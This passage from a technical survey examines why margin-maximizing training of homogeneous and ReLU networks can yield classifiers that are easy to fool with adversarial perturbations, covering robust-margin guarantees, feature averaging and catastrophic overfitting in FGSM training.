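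Their theorem for clean training leads to a KKT point of a margin problem with an unusual objective:

$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j=\lambda_{\max}}\lambda_j\theta_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(\theta;x_i)\ge1\;\text{ for all } i.$$

When all parameters grow together along the scaling curve, those with the highest rate eventually dominate the norm, and the contribution of the others becomes negligible. The highest-rate parameters are only the output bias in the two-layer network, and the weights and bias of the last layer in the image classifier ResNet-18. The theorem assumes that the suitably normalized parameters converge and that the network cannot separate the data without the highest-rate parameters.

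Kunin and colleagues showed in a linear example that this bias can reduce robustness. The data fill two balls of radius $r$ centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 1. One model has a single parameter for each coordinate of $w$, while the other builds some coordinates as products of several parameters, which gives those parameters a lower rate.

Requiring margin one on a whole ball is the same as requiring it at every $\ell_2$ perturbation of the ball's centre. The example therefore also describes the robust-margin problem for two training examples with perturbation radius $\varepsilon=r$. Their formulas give the following robust radii when the part of $\mu$ in the low-rate coordinates has length $0.5$:

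| Perturbation radius ε | Homogeneous model | Quasi-homogeneous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Both models withstand the training attack, but the quasi-homogeneous model relies as much as possible on the free, low-rate coordinates. When $\varepsilon$ is small, it can rely on them almost entirely, and its robust radius then falls toward $0.5$, although a classifier with radius $1$ exists.

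When $\varepsilon$ is $0.5$ or less, the low-rate coordinates can separate the data on their own and the theorem no longer applies. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that training then discards the highest-rate parameters and minimizes the norm of those with the next highest rate. Their simulations agree with this.

The theorem is stated only for clean training. The robust output margin under an exact attack follows the same scaling rule as the clean margin and meets the theorem's regularity conditions. The theorem therefore extends to exact adversarial training if its convergence and separability assumptions hold for the perturbed data.

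### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Cai and colleagues cover networks that do not follow any exact scaling rule. Their condition relaxes Euler's identity, allowing the error

$$\big|\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x),\theta\rangle-M f(\theta;x)\big|$$

to grow at most like $\|\theta\|^{M-1}$, while the output itself can grow like $\|\theta\|^M$. Similar bounds limit the size of the output and its gradient. Networks with biases, residual connections, or smooth activations such as GELU satisfy the condition, as do ResNets without batch normalization. Normalization layers and softmax attention do not.

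At large parameter values, such a network approaches a homogeneous one, its homogenization:

$$f_H(\theta;x)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{f(r\theta;x)}{r^M}.$$

If the clean loss falls below a threshold that depends on the error in Euler's identity, a modified margin rises from then on, and the parameter direction converges. Under an extra smoothness assumption, the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the standard margin problem for $f_H$. This assumption excludes ReLU networks, and also two-layer GELU networks, because their homogenization is a ReLU network. If the network is twice differentiable, the results extend to gradient descent with any constant step size, although a larger step requires a smaller loss at the start of the analysis.

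For a two-layer network with an output bias, this theorem and that of Kunin and colleagues apply to different data. Cai and colleagues' threshold requires the homogeneous part of the network to classify every example correctly, while Kunin and colleagues assume that the data cannot be separated without the bias. The theorems therefore do not conflict, even though the homogenization $f_H$ has no output bias and Kunin and colleagues' objective contains only that bias. The homogenization lacks the bias because dividing by $r^2$ removes it in the limit. When the bias is not needed to separate the data, the KKT conditions for $f_H$ make the bias component of the parameter direction zero, as Kunin and colleagues conjectured.

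Cai and colleagues also prove their results only for clean data. When a nearly homogeneous network is trained against an exact attack, the margin still rises and the direction still converges if the bounds hold for all inputs within the perturbation radius. The KKT result does not carry over directly because it assumes smoothness, so this argument does not establish that the limit direction is a KKT point.

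## Why can ordinary margin maximization produce networks that are easy to fool?

For nonlinear classifiers, a larger normalized margin does not always mean a larger robust radius. On some datasets, every network at a KKT point of the standard margin problem is easy to fool, even though a robust network exists.

### Why a larger margin might help

If the parameters have norm one, an attacker must lower the output margin of a training example by at least $\bar\gamma$ to change its predicted class. Each unit of distance lowers it by at most the Lipschitz constant $\beta$, so the robust radius $R_i$ of the example satisfies

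$$R_i\ge\frac{\bar\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In a fully connected ReLU network, $\beta$ is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices, because ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. If the squared norms of $L$ layers add up to one, this product is at most $L^{-L/2}$. For two layers that is $\tfrac12$, so the robust radius is at least twice the normalized margin. Clean training raises the smoothed margin once the loss is small, so this guarantee improves as training continues.

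Lyu and Li checked whether robustness also improves. They tested one of their MNIST networks, which has four layers and no biases after the first layer, at five points during training.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
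| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

They then ran an attack that searches for the shortest successful perturbation of each image, and measured the share of images that withstood every perturbation up to a given Euclidean length, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On the training images, each later network was more robust than the one before for lengths below about 0.3. At some larger lengths, the last network was little or no better than the three before it, but it was always clearly better than the first. On the test images, the five networks hardly differed for lengths below about 0.2. Beyond that, robustness rose from each of the first four networks to the next, and the last was clearly better than the first.

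The normalized margin grew 21-fold over this period, but Lyu and Li note that robustness did not grow at the same speed. They suggest that the steepness $\beta$ near the images also changed during training. In a later talk, *Implicit Bias and Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Li (2024) described longer training as only "slightly useful" for robustness. He also warned that the familiar two-dimensional picture, in which the largest margin gives the most robust boundary, may be misleading in high dimensions.

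The experiment compares one network with itself at different times, so it does not show how the final network compares with the most robust network that fits the same data.

### Robust networks exist, but training does not find them

Vardi and colleagues made this comparison for two-layer ReLU networks with trainable biases in the first layer. Their training examples lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. Any two examples are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart, so when both classes occur, no classifier can achieve a robust radius larger than order $\sqrt d$.

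A network with one neuron per example reaches this order. Suppose the inner product of any two different examples is at most $\rho d$ in absolute value, for some fixed $\rho<1$. Give neuron $j$ the output weight $y_j$ and set

$$w_j=\frac{2x_j}{(1-\rho)d},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The input to neuron $j$ is then $1$ at its own example and at most $-1$ at every other example. A perturbation of length $\tfrac{1-\rho}4\sqrt d$ changes the input to any neuron by at most $\tfrac12$, so the example's own neuron stays on, all others stay off, and the predicted class does not change. With high probability, random points on the sphere meet the condition for $\rho=\tfrac12$, as long as their number grows only polynomially with $d$.

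Gradient flow on clean data does not find such a network if the examples are close enough to orthogonal. Let $m$ be the number of training examples, $p$ the largest absolute inner product between two of them, and $c$ a lower bound on the share of each class. The theorem assumes that

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

Under this assumption, for every KKT point of the standard margin problem there is a vector

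$$z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i,\qquad \eta>0,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}\right),$$

that fools the network on the whole training set. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example brings the output down to $-1$ or lower, and adding $z$ to any negative example raises it to $1$ or higher. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, so that $p$ stays bounded, and $m$ is proportional to $d$, the length of $z$ stays bounded as $d$ grows, while the best possible robust radius grows like $\sqrt d$. For random points on the sphere, the theorem allows roughly $\sqrt d$ examples, and the perturbation has length of order $d^{1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors.

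The theorem holds for any width and for any initialization from which gradient flow reaches a small loss. The direction of $z$ depends only on the training data, so an attacker who knows the data can find it without knowing the network. Vardi and colleagues connect this with the observations that a single perturbation often fools a real network on many inputs and that a perturbation made for one network often fools others.

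### An example with 10,000 orthogonal inputs

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict between margin and robustness with a dataset in which the $i$-th example is $\sqrt d$ times the $i$-th unit vector. Take $d=10{,}000$. Each of the 10,000 examples has one coordinate equal to 100 and all others equal to zero. The first 5,000 are positive and the rest are negative. Writing $u_j$ for the $j$-th coordinate of an input $u$, their two networks are

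$$N(u)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.02\,u_j-1),\qquad N'(u)=\sum_j y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.01\,u_j).$$

$N$ is the robust network from above with $\rho=0$. $N'$ has weights half as large and no biases. Both networks output exactly $1$ or $-1$ at every example, with the correct sign.

We must balance the parameters of $N$ and $N'$ before comparing their normalized margins, because a neuron computes the same function if we multiply its input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weight by the same number. For a neuron with input weights $w$, bias $b$ and output weight $v$, the smallest squared norm this rescaling can give is $2|v|\,\|(w,b)\|$. This is $2\sqrt{0.02^2+1}\approx2.0004$ for each neuron in $N$, or about 20,004 for the whole network. It is $2\cdot0.01=0.02$ for each neuron in $N'$, or 200 for the whole network. $N'$ therefore has about 100 times the normalized margin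 of $N$.

The robust radii differ in the other direction. At the first example, only the first neuron of $N$ is on. An attacker must lower $u_1$ from 100 to 50 to bring the output to zero, so the robust radius is 50 if an output of zero counts as an error. To make the output negative, the attacker must also raise a coordinate of the other class above 50, for a total distance of about 71.

In $N'$, the neurons of the other class have input zero at this example, so any increase switches them on. Raising all 5,000 negative coordinates by 0.02 and lowering $u_1$ by the same amount brings the output to zero. This perturbation has length 1.41.

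Vardi and colleagues use $N'$ to illustrate the conflict and do not show that it is a KKT point. In fact it is not one if the biases are trainable. The KKT conditions would give each neuron a bias equal to the coefficient of $x_j$ in its weight vector, and that coefficient is not zero. A network with a much larger margin merges all neurons of the same class into one:

$$M(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(0.01\sum_{j\le5000}u_j\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(0.01\sum_{j>5000}u_j\Big).$$

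$M$ also outputs $1$ or $-1$ at every example. Each of its two weight vectors has length $0.01\sqrt{5000}\approx0.71$, so its squared parameter norm is only 2.83. An attacker can fool it on a positive example by lowering every positive coordinate and raising every negative one by 0.01, a perturbation of length 1.

| | N | N′ | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Squared parameter norm | 20,004 | 200 | 2.83 |
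| Normalized margin | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Steepness toward the boundary | 0.02 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Robust radius | 50 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Steepness here is the drop in output per unit of distance along the shortest attack, before any rescaling of the parameters. The network with the largest normalized margin has the smallest robust radius. The Lipschitz bound holds for all three networks but guarantees a radius of only 0.0001 for $N$ and 0.71 for $M$.

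$M$ is a KKT point of the standard margin problem when the networks have no biases. With trainable biases, a similar two-neuron network satisfies the KKT conditions. It has a squared norm of 2.45 and the same robust radius of 1. The theorem does not cover this dataset because it allows at most 3,333 examples for orthogonal inputs in 10,000 dimensions.

### How the proof works

The proof uses the form that the KKT conditions give to each neuron. For a neuron with input weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and output weight $v_j$, they require

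$$w_j=v_j\sum_i y_i a_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_i y_i a_{ij},\qquad a_{ij}\ge0.$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the multiplier of example $i$ if the neuron is on at $x_i$, zero if it is off, and any value between the two if the neuron's input is exactly zero. Every weight vector is therefore a combination of training examples. For simplicity, suppose that every output weight is $1$ or $-1$, although the full proof does not need this assumption.

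The proof first shows that every training example has output margin exactly 1. If an example had a larger margin, its multiplier would be zero and it would not appear in any weight vector. Its output would then come only from the biases and its overlaps with the other examples, which are at most $p$ each. For these to add up to more than 1, some other example $x_r$ would need a total coefficient above $3/(d+1)$ in the neurons of one output sign. But $x_r$ has overlap $d$ with itself, so a coefficient this large would push its own margin above 1. Its multiplier would then also be zero, which contradicts its having a nonzero coefficient.

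Now take a positive example and subtract $z$. For a neuron with positive output weight,

$$w_j\cdot\sum_l y_lx_l\;\ge\;(d-mp)\sum_i a_{ij}\;\ge\;0,$$

because each example in the sum overlaps with itself by $d$ and with the other examples by at most $mp$ in total. Subtracting $z$ therefore cannot raise the input to any positive neuron, so the positive part of the output does not grow.

The input to a neuron with negative output weight rises by at least $\eta(d-mp)\sum_i a_{ij}$, by the same calculation. This doesn't affect the output while the neuron is off. But the neuron's input at the example is never below $-(p+1)\sum_i a_{ij}$, so a step with $\eta_1=(p+1)/(d-mp)$ brings the inputs of all negative neurons to zero or above. Any further increase in these inputs lowers the output.

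The remaining step is short because the negative neurons must give margin one to at least $cm$ negative examples, so their coefficients add up to at least order $cm/d$. A step with $\eta_2$ of order $1/(cm)$ therefore lowers the output from $1$ to $-1$. The vector $\sum_l y_lx_l$ has length of order $\sqrt{md}$, and multiplying this by $1/(cm)$ gives the length of $z$ in the theorem.

### How far the result extends beyond its assumptions

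The limit on $m$ rules out large datasets and datasets whose examples form clusters. Vardi and colleagues relax this limit by applying the conditions only to the examples whose margin is exactly one. The full dataset can then be arbitrarily large, but the conclusion covers only those examples, and whether they meet the conditions depends on the trained network.

Their experiments suggest that the limit on $m$ is stricter than necessary. They trained two-layer networks of width 1,000 on random points with random labels, in dimensions from 100 to 1,000. The number of examples ranged from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$, or about 32 to 32,000 when $d$ is 1,000. They steadily raised the learning rate and stopped when the exponential loss fell below $10^{-30}$. They counted an example as on the margin if its output margin was within 10% of the smallest.

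All examples were on the margin for the smallest datasets, as the theorem predicts, and at least 92% were for the larger ones. In every case, a single perturbation along $\sum_i y_ix_i$, summed over the margin examples, changed the predictions on all of them at a length well below $\sqrt d$. With as many examples as dimensions, increasing the width from 100 to 8,000 barely changed this length.

The comparison with a robust network is less clear for the largest datasets, because the robust construction needs one neuron per example. It therefore does not prove that a network of width 1,000 could be robust on 32,000 examples.

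### Clustered data and new inputs

A perturbation that fools a network on its training examples might not fool it on new inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs by replacing the individual examples with clusters. Each input comes from one of $k$ clusters, and all inputs from the same cluster have the same label. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, and the noise around them is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ per coordinate.

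They proved that with at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, every KKT point of the standard margin problem has two properties with high probability:

- It classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even if the network has many more parameters than training examples.
- A single vector along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $y_j$ is now the label of cluster $j$, changes its prediction on nearly all new inputs. The length of this vector is $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2k)})$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the share of clusters in each class.

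The fragility of the trained networks does not come from the data, because other classifiers are robust on the same data. A network with one neuron per cluster also classifies new inputs correctly, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. For tight clusters, even copying the label of the nearest training example gives a robust radius of order $\sqrt d$.

The number of training examples can now be much larger than the dimension, because only the cluster centres have to be nearly orthogonal. The gap between the trained and the robust network grows like $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, so the theorem shows no conflict when $k$ is small.

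The result also applies mainly to very high dimensions. With $\sigma=1$, its conditions hold only above about 1.4 million dimensions, even for two clusters. With exactly orthogonal centres and much less noise, $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, the conditions allow 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions.

Frei and colleagues explain the fragility by comparison with the linear classifier that has weights $\tfrac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$. This classifier labels the data correctly, but its output responds to changes along all $k$ cluster centres at once, whereas the robust network responds only to changes along the centre of the input's own cluster. Their proof shows that networks at KKT points, although nonlinear, are as sensitive as the linear classifier to combined changes along all the centres.

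### Feature averaging

The theorems about KKT points describe a limit that training approaches very slowly, and they do not determine what the weights look like. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that on clustered data, gradient flow from a small initialization leads to a network like $M$, in which each neuron points along the average of the cluster centres of one class instead of a single centre.

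Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for gradient descent after a finite number of steps. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, who proved the margin theorem for clean training, are among the authors. The cluster centres are exactly orthogonal, the two classes have similar numbers of clusters, and the output weights stay fixed during training. Let $\eta$ now be the learning rate. From about $1/\eta$ steps onward, and up to a number of steps exponential in roughly $\sqrt k$, the weight vector of each positive neuron is close to a multiple of

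$$\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters. The negative neurons behave in the same way. The network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but almost none of them withstand a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

This result shows that the fragility does not depend on unrealistically long training. But it assumes a small initialization and a dimension that grows at least like $k^{10}$, while the theorem of Frei and colleagues assumes neither. In a simulation with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than $k^{10}$, the neurons still learned averages.

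The choice of labels also affects robustness. Li and colleagues proved that if the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, each neuron learns a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier with a robust radius of order $\sqrt d$, without adversarial training. Cluster labels alone don't guarantee this, because another network predicts the clusters almost perfectly and is still easy to fool, but gradient descent tends to find the robust solution for this task.

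ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with all ten labels withstood PGD attacks better than those trained on the same images merged into two classes. This result agrees with the theory but does not test it directly, because image classes are not orthogonal clusters.

### An activation function that removes the conflict

Margin maximization favours averaging because it requires a smaller parameter norm. Suppose one class has $k$ clusters with orthogonal centres of length one, and the network must output 1 at each centre. With a separate neuron for each cluster, the smallest squared parameter norm is $2k$. A single neuron along the average direction has cosine $1/\sqrt k$ with each centre, so it needs larger weights than any one of the separate neurons, but its squared norm is only $2\sqrt k$.

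Min and Vidal changed the activation function so that a neuron responds much less to inputs at a large angle to its weights. In their network, the contribution of a neuron to the output is

$$v\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

where $p$ now denotes the power. With $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For inputs of length one, a higher power multiplies the response of an active neuron by the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$, raised to the power $p-1$. The network is still homogeneous of order 2.

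The averaged neuron now needs a squared norm of $2k^{p/2}$, while separate neurons still need $2k$ in total. These values are equal at $p=2$, and separate neurons need the smaller squared norm from $p=3$ on. This comparison covers only two candidate solutions, but it shows that margin maximization does not always favour the less robust one.

Min and Vidal then compared the robustness of two explicit classifiers on $K$ clusters with centres of length one and little noise. The averaged ReLU classifier fails at perturbations slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$, which is about 0.32 for 10 clusters. The classifier with one neuron per cluster and $p\ge2$ withstands nearly all perturbations shorter than $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$, which is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can do better.

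Whether training reaches the robust classifier is still a conjecture, for powers from 3 up to some limit. If the power is too high, neurons hardly respond to anything and training stalls. Min and Vidal proved a partial result about the early phase of training from a small initialization, when the neurons change direction but stay small. Their training set for this result consists of the exact cluster centres:

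- With $p=1$, a positive neuron that is close to the average direction of its class stays close to it.
- With $p\ge3$, a positive neuron that starts outside a small region around the average direction never enters it.
- A positive neuron close to the centre of a positive cluster stays close to it in both cases.

In simulations with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with $p=1$ learned the two class averages, while networks with $p=3$ learned all 10 cluster centres and were much more robust. Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using Adam and a standard initialization. Robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks increased with $p$, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

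### Weights that training never changes

Ordinary training can also produce fragile networks for a reason unrelated to margin maximization. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a linear subspace, leaving $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component in the unused directions, and the weights keep their random initial values there throughout training.

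An attacker can exploit these leftover weights. If a fraction $q$ of the neurons is on at an input in the subspace, the gradient of the output in the unused directions has length at least $\sqrt{q\ell/(2d)}$ with high probability. For 784-pixel images in a 32-dimensional subspace, with half of the neurons on, this is about 0.49. Melamed and colleagues also proved that changes along a single direction outside the subspace can fool the network at every input in it. If $\ell$ is a constant fraction of $d$ and enough neurons are on, the length of the change needed is at most proportional to the network's output at that input. After a realistic number of training steps, the output at the examples on the margin is at most of order $(\log d)^2$, while typical inputs have length $\sqrt d$. The proof that a single direction is enough requires $\ell$ to be much larger than the number of neurons, which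 at $d=10{,}000$ limits the network to at most a couple of dozen neurons.

Margin maximization would eventually remove this weakness, but slowly. At a KKT point, every weight vector is a combination of training examples, so perturbations orthogonal to the data subspace don't change the output. The leftover weight components outside that subspace become negligible only as the components inside it grow, and the weight norm grows logarithmically with training time.

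Faster remedies are to use a smaller initialization or to add a penalty on the squared weights that shrinks the leftover weights at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initialization on three-layer networks, using random data and MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's initial weights moved the decision boundary much further from the data in the unused directions, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace.

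## What does a KKT point of the robust-margin problem guarantee about the training points?

If the attack used during training is exact, a KKT point of the robust-margin problem correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training example. This follows from the problem's constraints, which training has already met, up to scale, by the time the convergence theorem applies. The stationarity condition only narrows down which feasible networks training can approach.

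### Constraints and stationarity

A parameter vector $\theta$ is feasible for the robust-margin problem if its robust output margins $m_i(\theta)$ are all at least 1. Every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of a training example then has an output with the correct sign and magnitude at least 1. The robust radius of each example is therefore larger than $\varepsilon$, whether or not $\theta$ is a stationary point.

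The convergence theorem for exact attacks assumes that the adversarial loss falls below 1 at some time $t_0$. Every $m_i$ is then positive, so rescaling the parameters gives a feasible point without changing any prediction. For example, if the loss is 0.5, every $m_i$ is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, and multiplying all parameters of a two-layer network by about 1.2 satisfies the constraints. The loss keeps falling after $t_0$, so every $m_i$ stays positive for the rest of training. Someone who only needs robustness within $\varepsilon$ on the training examples could stop training at $t_0$.

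After $t_0$, training moves toward parameters whose norm no small step can reduce, to first order, without violating a constraint. This can raise the robust margin without making the network harder to fool. In the two-parameter network from the section on adversarial examples, the output factors as

$$f(a,b;x)=(2-x)\Big(a^2\big(1+x+\tfrac12x^2\big)+b^2\Big).$$

The second factor is always positive, so the output changes sign only at $x=2$. The robust radius of the training example at $x=0$ is therefore 2 for every choice of $a$ and $b$. Exact adversarial training reaches a robust margin of 1.92, compared with 1.72 for clean training, but the robust radius is 2 in both cases.

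A KKT point can also be less robust than another feasible classifier. For the two examples $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ with an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.5, the only KKT direction of a plain linear classifier is $(3,1)$, whose boundary is at $\ell_\infty$ distance 1.75 from the examples. The direction $(1,0)$ also satisfies the constraints after rescaling, and its boundary is at distance 2.

### How far the guarantee extends beyond ε

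A Lipschitz bound gives some robustness beyond the training radius. Scale the parameters to norm one, and let $\beta$ bound the change in output per unit of Euclidean distance. An input at distance $\varepsilon+s$ from an example is at distance $s$ from some point of the training ball, where the output margin is at least $\bar\gamma_\varepsilon$. The output margin at the input is therefore at least $\bar\gamma_\varepsilon-\beta s$, which is positive as long as $s<\bar\gamma_\varepsilon/\beta$. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers, $\beta$ is at most $L^{-L/2}$, as in the clean case, so the robust radius satisfies

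$$R_i\;\ge\;\varepsilon+\frac{\bar\gamma_\varepsilon}{\beta}\;\ge\;\varepsilon+L^{L/2}\,\bar\gamma_\varepsilon.$$

For network A, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with the example $(3,1)$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the last expression is about 1.29. The true robust radius is 1.41.

The smoothed robust margin never exceeds $\bar\gamma_\varepsilon$ and never decreases after $t_0$. Using it in place of $\bar\gamma_\varepsilon$ therefore gives a lower bound on the robust radius that also never decreases after $t_0$, although the robust radius itself can shrink.

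The bound can be far too pessimistic for a wide network. Take the network $N$ that Vardi and colleagues built for 10,000 orthogonal examples, each with one coordinate equal to 100 and the rest zero. Each example has its own neuron, which switches on when that coordinate exceeds 50. An attacker with $\varepsilon=10$ can lower the coordinate to 90, which reduces the output margin from 1 to 0.8, but cannot raise any other coordinate far enough to switch on its neuron. The guaranteed distance beyond $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 divided by a bound on the steepness of $N$, and it depends on which bound one uses:

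| Steepness bound for N | Value | Guaranteed distance beyond ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared parameter norm | 10,002 | 0.00008 |
| Largest steepness at any input | 2 | 0.4 |
| Largest steepness within distance 50 of the example | 0.02 | 40 |

The last row is exact, since the robust radius of $N$ is 50. The first row corresponds to the bound $L^{L/2}\bar\gamma_\varepsilon$ and is too small by a factor of about 500,000. The bound includes the weights of all 10,000 neurons, although only one of them affects the output near any given example.

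The general bound is even weaker under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because changing each of $d$ coordinates by $s$ moves the input a Euclidean distance of $s\sqrt d$. The guaranteed extra radius is therefore smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

### How this fits with the negative results for clean training

Vardi and colleagues proved that on nearly orthogonal data, a single small perturbation causes misclassification by the network at every KKT point of the standard margin problem. This is consistent with the guarantee above, because the standard problem constrains only the clean examples.

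In the example with 10,000 inputs and $\varepsilon=10$, no rescaled copy of the fragile network $N'$ satisfies the robust constraints, because the worst perturbation of length 10 lowers the output margin of $N'$ from 1 to about $-6.1$. $N$ has a worst-case margin of 0.8, and multiplying its parameters by $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$ raises this to 1. The rescaled network satisfies every constraint, but its squared parameter norm is about 25,000, compared with 200 for $N'$.

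The same reasoning applies to all datasets that the clean theorem covers. If $\varepsilon$ is at least the length of the fooling perturbation $z$, then the inputs $x_i-z$ for positive examples and $x_i+z$ for negative ones lie in the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the training points. Every KKT point of the standard problem misclassifies these inputs, so no rescaling of such a KKT point is feasible for the robust problem. Exact adversarial training that brings the loss below 1 must therefore converge to a direction different from those of the standard problem's KKT points.

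The theorem states the length of $z$ only up to a constant, but for exactly orthogonal examples the argument behind it gives a number. With $k$ examples in each class, $z$ is the signed sum of all examples multiplied by

$$\eta=\frac1d+\frac{2(d+k)}{dk},$$

and its length is $\eta\sqrt{2kd}$. The theorem allows up to 3,333 examples in 10,000 dimensions. For 1,666 examples in each class, the length is about 8.7. An attack with $\varepsilon=10$ therefore excludes every clean KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network, whatever its width. If the network has at least 3,332 neurons, the robust problem still has feasible points, because it can give each example its own neuron as $N$ does.

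The KKT points of the robust problem have a robust radius above 10, but the argument does not show that their radius is close to 50, or even above 11.

Although $N$ is feasible, exact gradient flow with $\varepsilon=10$ cannot converge to its direction, because $N$ is not a KKT point of the robust problem. Each neuron in $N$ is on only at the worst perturbation of its own example. The KKT conditions give such a neuron a nonnegative bias, but the biases in $N$ are negative. A neuron at a KKT point can have a negative bias only if worst perturbations of examples from the other class switch it on or bring its input exactly to zero.

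A network with lower thresholds can meet the constraints with a smaller norm. If each neuron switches on at 10 instead of 50, the attack still cannot switch on any neuron of another example. With weights large enough to meet the constraints, this network has a squared norm of about 2,500, a tenth of the rescaled $N$'s. Minimizing the norm thus favours thresholds no higher than the training attack requires.

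### What happens when ε is small

If the attack is shorter than $z$, some KKT points of the clean problem may remain feasible for the robust problem. They need not be KKT points of the robust problem, because its stationarity condition uses gradients at the perturbed inputs. The negative result still applies when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

For a fixed dataset that meets the conditions of the clean theorem, consider KKT points of the robust problem whose norms stay bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The perturbed inputs in their KKT conditions approach the clean examples, so any limit of these points satisfies the equations for weights and biases that the clean proof uses. The perturbation $z$ therefore fools the limiting network and, because the output changes continuously with the parameters, also fools the KKT points themselves once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. These networks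 withstand the training attack, but if $z$ is much shorter than $\sqrt d$, they are still far less robust than the best network for the same data.

This argument does not determine how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. For $\varepsilon$ between that threshold and the length of $z$, neither this argument nor the exclusion argument applies. It is not known whether the robust radius in this range stays near the length of $z$, rises gradually with $\varepsilon$, or jumps.

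### When the attack misses the worst perturbation

The guarantee is much weaker for the FGSM, FGM and PGD perturbations in Lv and Zhu's theorem, because the constraints apply only at the inputs the attack returns. The Lipschitz bound implies that the prediction is also correct in a small neighbourhood of each such input, but this neighbourhood usually does not include the clean example.

A network with one input and three neurons shows how this can go wrong:

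$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(4x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-4x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5)=|4x+1|-0.5.$$

The last neuron has input weight zero and bias 0.5, so the network is homogeneous of order 2. The training example is $x=0$ with label $+1$, and the attacker may move it by up to 1. At $x=0$ the output is 0.5 and the slope is positive, so FGSM moves the input to $-1$, where the output is 2.5. This easily satisfies the constraint. But at $x=-0.25$ the output is $-0.5$, so the network misclassifies an input well inside the ball. PGD with small steps would find this input because it recomputes the slope at each step.

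Here the FGSM perturbation even makes the example easier to classify than the clean input. The training loss is low because the attack failed, and the loss does not distinguish this network from a robust one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The same failure occurs in practice. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called it catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. During FGSM training, accuracy under a PGD attack suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images, so the problem is not a failure to generalize to new images. Wong et al. trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 of the pixel range. Plain FGSM training gave 85% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. Starting FGSM from a random point in the ball, with a step of 10/255, raised PGD accuracy to 46%, but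 with a step of 16/255 it was again 0.00%.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked the collapse on test images in a similar setting. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so the one-step FGSM attack was nearly as effective as the stronger, multi-step PGD attack.

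They traced the change to the shape of the loss around each image. FGSM is exact if the input gradient is constant across the ball, so they measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball. Within one epoch, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image then gave almost no information about the rest of the ball.

The same collapse occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at a radius of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

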